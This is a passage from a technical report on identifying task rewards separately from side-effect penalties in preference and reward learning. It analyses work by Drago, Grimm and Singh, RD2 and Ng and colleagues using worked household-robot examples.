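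These errors matter when the robot reuses the penalty on a new task. Suppose a shortcut on a laundry errand saves time worth 0.9 but requires one step on the rug. The true total is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the robot should go around. With the penalty from the top row, the total is 0.9 − 0.75 = +0.15, so the robot crosses the rug. The robot also earns 0.25 for any step that pushes the box closer to its old destination.

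Assumptions about signs limit c on one side only. If the task reward never favours touching the rug, c cannot be above 1, which rules out the bottom row, but any value between 0 and 1 is still possible.

### Adding one exclusion restriction

Suppose the designer also assumes that the task reward ignores the rug. The learned rug weight in T′ is −(1 − c)/2, which is zero only when c is 1. A learner that starts from (0.75, −0.25) and (0.25, −0.75) can keep their sum fixed and increase their difference until one part has no weight on the rug. Doubling the difference gives the true weights, (1, 0) and (0, −1).

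With the restriction, the learner can also tell which part is the task reward, because it must be the one that has zero rug weight. If the learner swaps the two parts, the supposed task reward has a rug weight of −(1 + c)/2, which is never zero.

This works because the rug sets the scale for measuring disagreement. If only the penalty depends on the rug, an extra step on it changes the sum and the disagreement by the same amount. The learner can infer the change in the sum from ordinary preferences, then estimate how much a disagreement of that size raises the score for "incomparable". It can then measure disagreements caused by other features on the same scale.

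The restriction alone isn't enough if the penalty may depend on progress. Pushing a heavy box might scrape the floor, whether or not there is a rug. Ordinary comparisons reveal only that the total weights are (1, −1). Both T = (1, 0) with S = (0, −1) and T = (2, 0) with S = (−1, −1) fit that total. In the second case, the owner values progress more but also minds the scraping. A step of progress and a step on the rug each cause a disagreement of 1 in the first case, while a step of progress causes a disagreement of 3 in the second. The "incomparable" answers therefore separate the two cases, although they couldn't have fixed the scale without the restriction.

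Together, the two sources of information require much less than the basic rank condition, which allows no overlap between what the task features and the side-effect features can produce. One feature that counts toward the penalty but not the task is enough, even if the two parts share other features, such as speed. But if the owner doesn't care about the rug at all, the restriction holds for every c and the scale remains unknown.

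### Three or more objectives

An owner might care about noise as well as dirt, which makes three objectives. The general formula replaces |ΔT − ΔS|/√2 with the standard deviation of the differences times the square root of the number of objectives. The answers then depend only on the sum of the three differences and on how spread out they are. Drago and colleagues prove that infinitely many splits give the same answers, even if the learner knows κ. If the three differences are the coordinates of a point, rotating it around the line where all three are equal changes neither their sum nor their spread.

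Here is one such rotation, original to this report. The weights are for progress, rug and noise, in that order:

| | True weights | Equally good fit |
|---|---|---|
| First objective | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, −2/3, 1/3) |
| Second objective | (0, −1, 0) | (−1/3, −2/3, −2/3) |
| Third objective | (0, 0, −1) | (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) |

The two columns have the same totals, and each comparison has the same four probabilities in both. But in the right-hand column, the first objective rewards noise and the third rewards dirt.

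Exclusion restrictions can help here too. If the task ignores both the rug and the noise, only the true task reward fits, and the other two objectives are then unique except for their labels. The designer needs two restrictions because there are now two free numbers, the scale and the angle of rotation. (This also follows from the theorem but is original to this report.)

Drago and colleagues suspect that four answers can never identify more than a limited number of objectives to a satisfactory extent, whatever the formula.

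### Planning with the learned parts

A robot that uses the two parts only to choose between speed and cleanliness can tolerate some contamination. Suppose the designer puts a weight w on T′ and 1 − w on S′. The result is the same as putting a weight of

1/2 + c(w − 1/2)

on T and the rest on S. With c = 1/2, moving w from 0 to 1 moves the true weight on the task only from 0.25 to 0.75. The designer of a robot for a house with a priceless rug might put all the weight on the penalty, and the robot would still give a quarter of the weight to speed.

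If c is at most 1, the true weights are never negative. Drago and colleagues use this to prove that, for two objectives, every policy found with positive weights on both learned parts is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy improves one true objective without making the other worse. The policy that maximises the equally weighted sum is always correct. When c is less than 1, the robot may miss policies that strongly favour one objective. When c is greater than 1, extreme choices of w give one objective a negative true weight, and the robot could cause damage for its own sake. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend a κ₀ that is too large rather than too small. The earlier requirement about clear preferences keeps κ below 0.71, which gives a designer who accepts it a natural choice of κ₀.

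With three objectives, the same guarantee holds when the weights are close to equal. With more extreme weights, the robot may choose a policy that another policy beats on all three objectives. If c is 1 and the designer puts all the weight on one learned objective, another policy can improve on all three at once by at most a quarter of the largest range of any objective.

These guarantees apply to trade-offs between the same objectives in the same environment, so they don't cover the laundry errand, where S′ is added to a new task reward but still contains part of the old one.

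### Why fitting the model is difficult

The learner fits the weights by searching for the values that make the observed answers most likely. This search is easy for ordinary comparisons with linear features, because the negative log-likelihood is convex. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a method that always lowers the function's value can't get stuck at a worse local minimum.

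Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no sensible model with an "incomparable" answer has this property in the utility differences. They count a model as sensible if "equal" is the most likely answer when the runs are equally good, "better" is the most likely when one run is far better on every objective, and "incomparable" is the most likely when each run is far better on some objective.

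For two objectives, the proof considers pairs with ΔT = x and ΔS = −x, and assumes that the negative logarithm of each answer's probability is convex in x:

1. "Incomparable" must be the likeliest answer when x is very large or very negative, so its probability approaches a positive limit at both ends. A convex function with finite limits at both ends is constant, so this probability is the same for every x.
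2. "Equal" must be more likely than "incomparable" at x = 0 and less likely at both ends. If its probability approached a positive limit at one end, convexity would prevent it from falling on the way there, so it must approach zero at both ends.
3. The two preference answers then share what remains at the ends. Each must be less likely than "incomparable", which leaves both with positive limits, so they are constant too.
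4. With three constant probabilities, the probability of "equal" is also constant. Since it approaches zero at the ends, it is zero everywhere, which contradicts step 2.

The swap of labels gives a more intuitive reason. The true pair and the swapped pair fit equally well, but their average assigns half of the summed reward to each part. The two parts then never disagree, so the average can't explain why the owner keeps answering "incomparable". There are two valleys with higher ground between them. (This explanation is original to this report.)

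A program may stop at a local optimum. Drago and colleagues bound the error of such a solution by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The second is proportional to how often the person answers "incomparable", and more data doesn't reduce it. The "incomparable" answers that help to separate T from S therefore also make the fit less reliable. For two objectives, the paper describes a way to find the best solution overall by solving a finite number of convex problems. Finding an efficient method for three objectives is an open problem.

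### The gridworld illustration

The paper illustrates the theory in a 5-by-5 grid. The first objective rewards being in the bottom-right corner, and the second rewards being close to the top row. The agent collects rewards at every step, so time spent in the corner leaves less time near the top row. A third objective penalises cells next to obstacles. In each of 10 repetitions, a simulated expert compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step runs, and the learner fitted a separate weight for each of the 25 cells.

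With two objectives, the learner recovered the corner reward almost exactly and the row reward up to an added constant. With three objectives, part of the obstacle penalty showed up in the other two, and the reward for the top row became positive at the target corner. A rotation produces this kind of mixing. Because every run had 20 steps, the learner also could not determine the baseline of each objective.

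The expert answered exactly as the model predicts, and the learner had the correct value of κ. The experiment shows the difference between two and three objectives but doesn't test what happens when the scale is wrong. Drago and colleagues leave misspecified experts and a thorough evaluation to future work.

### Conflict or confusion

People can fail to choose for reasons other than conflict, such as an unclear video, an ambiguous question, or tiredness. Drago and colleagues acknowledge this but study only conflict. The constant b can absorb confusion that is equally common for every pair of runs, but not confusion that increases with the difference between the two runs.

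Suppose the owner's true weights are (1, 0) and (0, −1), but runs that differ in progress are harder to compare. Each extra step of progress then raises the "incomparable" score three times as much as conflict alone would. From comparisons that vary progress, rug contact and both together, a learner that assumes the task ignores the rug infers T = (2, 0) and S = (−1, −1). It concludes that pushing the box is harmful, when the owner was only unsure. The exclusion restriction can't prevent this error, because the confusion affects progress and the restriction concerns the rug. (This example is original to this report.)

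The paper contains no human data, but it cites behavioural research that supports the general idea. Tversky and Shafir found in 1992 that people put off a decision more often when the options conflict more. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found in 2022 that people who are allowed to defer choose more consistently than people who must choose. But Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when the options are similarly attractive, so an owner might answer "incomparable" for two deliveries that are equal under the model. These findings make it plausible that refusals carry information about conflict, but they fall well short of establishing the specific formula needed to recover T and S.

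The designer must also know how many objectives the person has. Drago and colleagues consider this reasonable, because the designer only has to know which criteria matter and tell the evaluator about them. A designer who doesn't know the number could try several and see which best predicts answers held back from training. Computing the smallest number of objectives that can explain a given set of preferences is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

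### Asking about each part separately

A more direct approach is to ask separately which run in each pair did the job better and which did less damage. Each set of answers then concerns one unknown reward, so the results on ordinary comparisons apply to T and S separately. The two parts can share every feature, and there is no rotation if a third question covers noise. Dai and colleagues used this approach for language models in 2024, with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. This approach needs a second signal for every pair, and the answers separate the parts only if people can ignore speed when they judge damage.

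*LEMUR* (2026) extends the idea to several teachers, with a separate reward model for each. Each teacher may care about several components, and the paper points out that a label constrains only one weighted combination of them. If a teacher always applies the same weights, the other combinations remain unknown. A second teacher therefore doesn't help separate T from S if both teachers weigh speed against damage in the same way.

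The designer can also state the weights. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each comparison comes with a set of weights, and the answer says which run is better under those weights. Two different weightings are enough to separate two parts. If A = 0.8T + 0.2S and B = 0.5T + 0.5S, then T = (5A − 2B)/3. Drago and colleagues object that this puts an extra burden on people, who have to quantify each objective before they can apply numerical weights. Mistakes in applying the weights also contaminate the result. If the owner in the rug example actually uses 0.7 and 0.3 when asked for 0.8 and 0.2, the learned task weights are about (0.83, −0.17) instead of (1, 0). (The calculations in this paragraph and the argument in the next are original to this report.)

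Separate questions reveal each reward only up to a factor that depends on how reliably the person answers, and the same owner may judge speed more reliably than damage. The learner then recovers T and S up to two different factors, so it can't determine how many minutes a clean rug is worth. Adding some overall comparisons solves this, because they reveal T + S up to a factor. Only one ratio of weights on the learned T and S gives a multiple of that sum, provided that T and S aren't multiples of each other.

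## Splitting a known reward by requiring independent components

Once the learner knows the summed reward in every state, further scores give it no new information about how to split that reward. It can still choose a split by taking, out of all the pairs that add up to the known reward, the pair with the highest value on some measure. Earlier methods mostly relied on a programmer to split the reward by hand. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, proposed a measure that lets a program find the split itself.

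### Components that can be collected separately

Grimm and Singh treat each component as a resource that an agent can collect. In a good split, each component is worth collecting, and an agent that pursues one collects little of the other.

For two components, let R = R₁ + R₂, and let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for R₁ and R₂. Let U₁(π₂) be the expected return of R₁ when the agent follows π₂, and define the other terms in the same way. The rule maximises

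J = [U₁(π₁) + U₂(π₂)] − [U₁(π₂) + U₂(π₁)],

averaged over starting states. The first bracket measures how much each policy collects of its own component, and the second how much it collects of the other one.

For example (with this report's own numbers), suppose a robot can carry one box to the kitchen or the study, after which it stops. Either delivery has a reward of 1.

| Split | Kitchen (R₁, R₂) | Study (R₁, R₂) | J |
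|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Everything in R₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One room each | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 − 0 = 2 |

In Grimm and Singh's method, a neural network gives each component a positive share of the reward in each state, and the shares add up to 1. The program adjusts the shares and the policies together. To estimate J, it has to run different policies from the same state, so it needs an environment it can reset.

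Grimm and Singh prove that, under a condition on the policies, the best split never divides a single state's reward between components. With fixed policies and positive rewards, the first bracket is largest when each state's whole reward goes to the component whose policy visits that state most. Updating the policies to suit the new split can only increase it further. The two brackets add up to the total reward that both policies collect, so J is twice the first bracket minus that total. J therefore rises unless the total grows by more than twice the gain in the first bracket, and the theorem's condition limits how much the total can change.

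### Experiments in a grid and in Atari games

The first test was a 5-by-5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, the program gave each corner its own component, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. Because the grid is symmetric, a left–right split and a top–bottom split have the same J, so the rule cannot distinguish them. (This observation is original to this report.) In some runs the program put all four corners into one component. Grimm and Singh reduced this problem by giving more weight to whichever component was closest to becoming zero.

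Grimm and Singh then split the scores of three Atari games, Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, into two, three, five or eight components. They measured how unevenly the program divided each reward on a scale from 0, for equal shares, to 1, for everything in one component. The averages ranged from 0.940 to 0.995. The value for two components in Pacman was 0.989, so the larger share was about 99.5% of the reward. The experiments therefore agree with the theorem, but the games contained no penalties because Grimm and Singh had clipped all rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

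The components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. Grimm and Singh also trained an agent that could only choose which component's policy to follow at each moment. In Seaquest and Assault, it learned faster than an agent trained from scratch but reached a lower final score. When they changed the games to give rewards in only part of the screen, it still learned faster and reached a competitive final score.

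*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to reset the environment. Its method also encourages the components to favour different actions. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one component mainly covered surfacing to deliver rescued divers and refill oxygen, and the other covered shooting sharks. A submarine that pursued only the shark component soon ran out of oxygen, which made it hard to keep collecting even that reward.

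### A unique split that is wrong

The calculations in this subsection are original to this report. Suppose a robot can push a box across the rug or around it. Crossing has a task reward of 4 and a side-effect penalty of −2, and going around has a task reward of 1 and no penalty. The learner knows only the totals, 2 and 1. If both components must be positive shares of the total, J has a maximum of 3, and only one split reaches it, apart from swapping the labels:

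| Route | True split (T, S) | Total | Split chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the rug | (4, −2) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| Around the rug | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |

The rule's components represent the two routes, so the whole score for crossing goes to one component, although the owner judges each route for two reasons, represented by T and S. On a new errand where crossing saves time worth 1.5, the true total for crossing is −0.5, so the robot should go around. If the robot uses the second component as its penalty, crossing totals 1.5 and going around totals 1, so it crosses. It also crosses if it uses the first component.

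The split is unique except for the labels, and it reproduces every score exactly. Neither fact is evidence that the split is correct, because its uniqueness comes entirely from the rule, and a different rule can produce a different unique split from the same scores.

The true split would have a J of 5, but the method excludes it because a positive share of a positive score can't be negative. If a step earns 1 for progress and loses 1 for dirt, the total is 0, so both shares are 0 and the learner can't distinguish this step from one that does nothing.

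Allowing negative components doesn't solve the problem, because J then has no maximum. For example, one component could value crossing at 1,002 and going around at −1,000, while the other values them at −1,000 and 1,001. The totals are still 2 and 1, but J is now 4,003, and larger numbers would raise it further. Restricting the components to positive shares gives J a maximum but excludes the true split.

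### Separating features instead of policies

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the requirement about policies with one about features. Each component should depend on as few features as possible and use information that the others don't.

They tested this in a small grid where an agent gains 2 for finding treasure and loses 2 for bumping into a monster. The program received only the total. When the agent did both at once, the total was 0, and the program split it into +1.92 and −1.84, close to the correct +2 and −2. This is the same situation as progress across a rug.

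It was right because the rule's assumption happened to be true. The program received the coordinates of the agent, the monster and the treasure as separate features. The reward for treasure really doesn't depend on the monster, and the penalty for the monster doesn't depend on the treasure. These are exclusion restrictions, which the program found by itself. Both parts use the agent's position, however, which leaves the same ambiguity as speed did in the rug example. (This last point is original to this report.)

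Results were less exact in Atari games, where the program had to work from images. In one frame of Gopher, the reward for catching a gopher was 0.8, and the program assigned 0.61 to one component and 0.21 to the other.

A reviewer of *RD2* criticised the rule as "dynamics-blind" because it ignores how actions change the environment. This could be an advantage for separating T from S. Moving the furniture doesn't change how much the owner minds dirt, but it does change which states a policy can reach, and so can change Grimm and Singh's split.

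Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, required each reward component's features to be sufficient to predict that component while containing little information about the others. When they trained policies on these features, the reward components were already known. They left the harder problem of learning the split and the policy together to future work.

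### Recovering hidden variables as a group

A robot with a camera doesn't receive progress and surface type as separate numbers, so it must learn some features before it can apply the rank condition for known features. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, study this problem for language models. A reward model that predicts which answers people prefer may learn to favour long or flattering answers. Ng and colleagues assume that hidden variables generate each text and try to recover the variables that reflect real preferences without the spurious ones.

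They recover these variables only as a group. If the hidden variables in a group are dirt (d) and noise (n), a learner might produce d + n and d − n instead. Each pair can be calculated from the other, so no information is lost, but neither learned variable measures dirt alone. Ng and colleagues call a group "subspace identifiable" if the learned variables are an invertible function of the true ones, which means they contain all the information in the group and nothing from outside it.

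This would be enough to separate T from S, because any penalty that depends on d and n can also be written in terms of d + n and d − n. The learner needs to know which variables belong together but doesn't need to identify each one. (This argument and the applications to robots below are original to this report.)

Their first theorem requires an observed label that stands for the spurious influence, such as the length of an answer. The group to recover consists of the hidden variables that are independent of the label. The text must determine all the hidden variables, and the label must have at least two values. Any event that depends on the spurious variables must also have a different probability under at least two values of the label.

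For the robot, the label could record whether the owner has rolled out the rug that day. The surface under the box would vary with the label, and progress would have to be independent of the label. If a vase stands in the same places with or without the rug, the theorem groups its position with progress, because it sorts variables only by whether they vary with the label.

Ng and colleagues discard the spurious variables, but a robot needs to keep the side-effect variables because the owner cares about them. If T depends only on the recovered variables, S depends only on the others, and the two groups are independent, the learner can average the scores of all steps with the same values of the recovered variables. This average is T plus a constant, and subtracting it from each score leaves S minus the same constant. The theorem doesn't guarantee this independence, since it allows the recovered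 variables to influence the spurious ones.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives a similar result that requires the learned variables to be independent of the environment the data come from.

### Using several labellers instead of a label

The second theorem of Ng and colleagues replaces the label with scores from several people, each of whom scores the texts using a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables. If one person uses variables 1 to 4 and another uses 3 to 5, the shared group is 3 and 4. This group can be recovered if the hidden variables and the people's weights both vary enough. There must be at least as many linearly independent sets of weights as hidden variables. People who use the same variables must also weight them differently enough that no fixed combination of their weights is always zero.

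If everyone uses all the relevant variables and no spurious variable influences everyone, the shared group is the one Ng and colleagues want. For a household robot, this can fail to separate T from S, because if everyone in the house cares about both progress and the rug, both belong to the shared group. The theorem would isolate the task variables only if, for each side effect, at least one person didn't mind it.

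### What the experiments found

All the experiments used a label, so they don't test the theorem about several labellers. In simulated data with a two-valued label, the learned and true groups predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

For the first text experiment, Ng and colleagues added "Yes, you are right" to some training answers so that agreement usually went with correctness. For the second, they used shoe reviews in which the positive ones mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. They then weakened or reversed these patterns in the test data and recorded each model's lowest accuracy:

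| Reward model | Agreement | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Earlier method for removing bias | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The improvement over the ordinary model is large, but an accuracy of 0.60 is close to guessing. A model trained only on the supposedly spurious variables reached 0.53 on the shoe reviews. If those variables had contained only the misleading pattern, reversing it should have pushed the accuracy well below one half, as it did for the ordinary model. They probably also contained some information about whether the review was positive. The separation may have failed, or one group of variables may really influence the other, which the theorem allows.

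### Which assumptions one approval stream can meet

A single stream of approval can meet the requirements for variety in the robot's situations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) requires every combination of the hidden factors to be observable, which for the rug means seeing progress and contact both separately and together. The robot can produce these combinations by varying its actions. The paper also warns that a program that discovers factors without labels may identify the wrong ones.

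The approvals can't serve as the label in the first theorem, because the group to be recovered must be independent of the label, and approval depends on both the task and the side effects. The designer would have to record something else, such as whether the rug was out, and justify assuming that it affects only one group.

One evaluator doing one job also can't meet the requirement for varied weights, because that person has only one set of weights and the second theorem needs at least ten independent sets for ten hidden variables. Scores from the same owner for different jobs could replace the other labellers, with the penalty as the shared part, but a penalty that stays the same across jobs doesn't meet the requirement either. If dirt always has a weight of −1 and noise −2, their weights never vary separately. The designer could treat −d − 2n as a single hidden variable, which the theorem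 could then recover up to scale, provided no task variable matters in every job.
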